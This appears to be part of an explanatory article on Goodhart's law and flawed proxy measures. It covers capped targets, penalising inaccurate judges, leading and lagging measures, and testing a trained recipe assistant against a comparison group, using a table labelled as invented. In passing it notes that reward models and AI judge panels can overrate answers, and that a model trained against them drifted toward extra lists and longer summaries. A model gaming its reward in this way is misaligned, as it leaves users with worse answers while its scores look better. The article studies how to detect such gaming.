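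Designers can also reduce the pressure by rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest score. Salespeople who have reached the standard then have less reason to harass customers. But a limit can become a target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the article, gives the example of a rule that capped flight crews' working hours. Airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, so some may have worked longer than before.

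Manheim supports these suggestions with reasoning and examples, not trials. An organisation can run its own trial by randomly assigning different measures to different groups and comparing how well each group serves the goal.

### Making judges pay for their mistakes

A reward model is not penalised for overrating an answer. In a panel of judges, the closest equivalent to a penalty is to give less weight to judges that are often wrong. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical errors. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Afrin and Shihab also found no weighting rule that reliably picked better answers than the plain average. Reducing one judge's influence does not help when the others make the same mistakes.

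When the judges are people or firms, the penalty can be money. Suppose a hospital pays an agency $10,000 for each nurse it recruits. If the agency gets the whole fee on the nurse's first day, it gains by sending anyone who interviews well. The hospital could instead hold back half the fee for a year and pay it only if the nurse has done good work, so that the agency loses $5,000 whenever it misjudges a nurse. The disadvantages are delay and the risk that a good nurse leaves for an unrelated reason, such as caring for a sick parent. The agency will charge more to cover such losses.

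An organisation can also check a measure against later results and revise it if the two disagree. Manheim describes research on self-driving cars that distinguishes *leading* measures, which are available early, from *lagging* ones, which arrive late but are closer to the goal. Hard braking could be a leading measure and crashes a lagging one. If cars that brake hard less often crash just as often as other cars, a regulator should stop rewarding gentle braking.

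Manheim recommends scheduled reviews of every measure. An expiry date is stricter, because payments based on the measure stop unless someone shows that it still tracks the goal. With an expiry date, officials in Hanoi would have had to estimate the number of living rats before they could keep paying for tails.

### A test for a running system

None of these safeguards can guarantee that a measure still works, so its users need to test it while the system is running. A good test includes:

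- a measure of the goal that nobody has optimised
- a comparison group that the optimisation does not affect
- results at several levels of optimisation pressure
- a count of distinct outputs

Suppose a company trains an assistant to suggest recipes and rewards it for thumbs-up ratings. The company randomly assigns users to the old version or to one of three versions with light, medium or strong training. A week later, it asks them whether they cooked the dish and liked it. It also gives each version the same request 100 times and calculates the effective number of different recipes. The figures in the table are invented. The thumbs-up ratings in the first row are the same in every case, so the company cannot tell from them which case it is facing.

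| Case and measure | Old version | Light training | Medium training | Strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case: thumbs-up ratings | 60% | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| Training works: cooked and liked | 40% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Ratings rise without any benefit: cooked and liked | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Training goes too far: cooked and liked | 40% | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| Variety collapses: cooked and liked | 40% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
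| Variety collapses: effective number of recipes | 30 | 19 | 8 | 2 |

A company that tested only the lightly trained version would see an improvement and might assume that more training would help further, even if it would go too far. If variety collapses, each user is happier with their recipe, and the company can tell only from the count of different recipes that almost everyone is getting the same two.

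The comparison group also guards against crediting a new version with a change it didn't cause. Suppose 30% of users cooked and liked their recipe in November, and 40% did in December, after the company introduced a new version. If the figure also rose to 40% among users who still had the old version, the likely cause is that people cook more during the holidays.

The company needs enough users to tell these cases apart. With 1,000 users per version, the difference between two percentages near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The fall from 46% to 33% would be much too large to put down to chance, but the fall from 46% to 44% could easily be chance.

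A second AI judge is a poor substitute for asking users. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, both kept out of their panels. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where they tended slightly to disagree. Simple statistics can give an earlier warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found the excess of lists and the longer summaries by comparing the model's outputs during training with the answers people had preferred. A change in length or format does not prove that answers have become worse, but the company can use it to choose which ones to read.

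If the company keeps using the follow-up survey to choose which version to release, the survey becomes part of the proxy and may favour dishes that people like to say they cooked. The company then needs a new measure, such as asking some users for a photograph of the meal.
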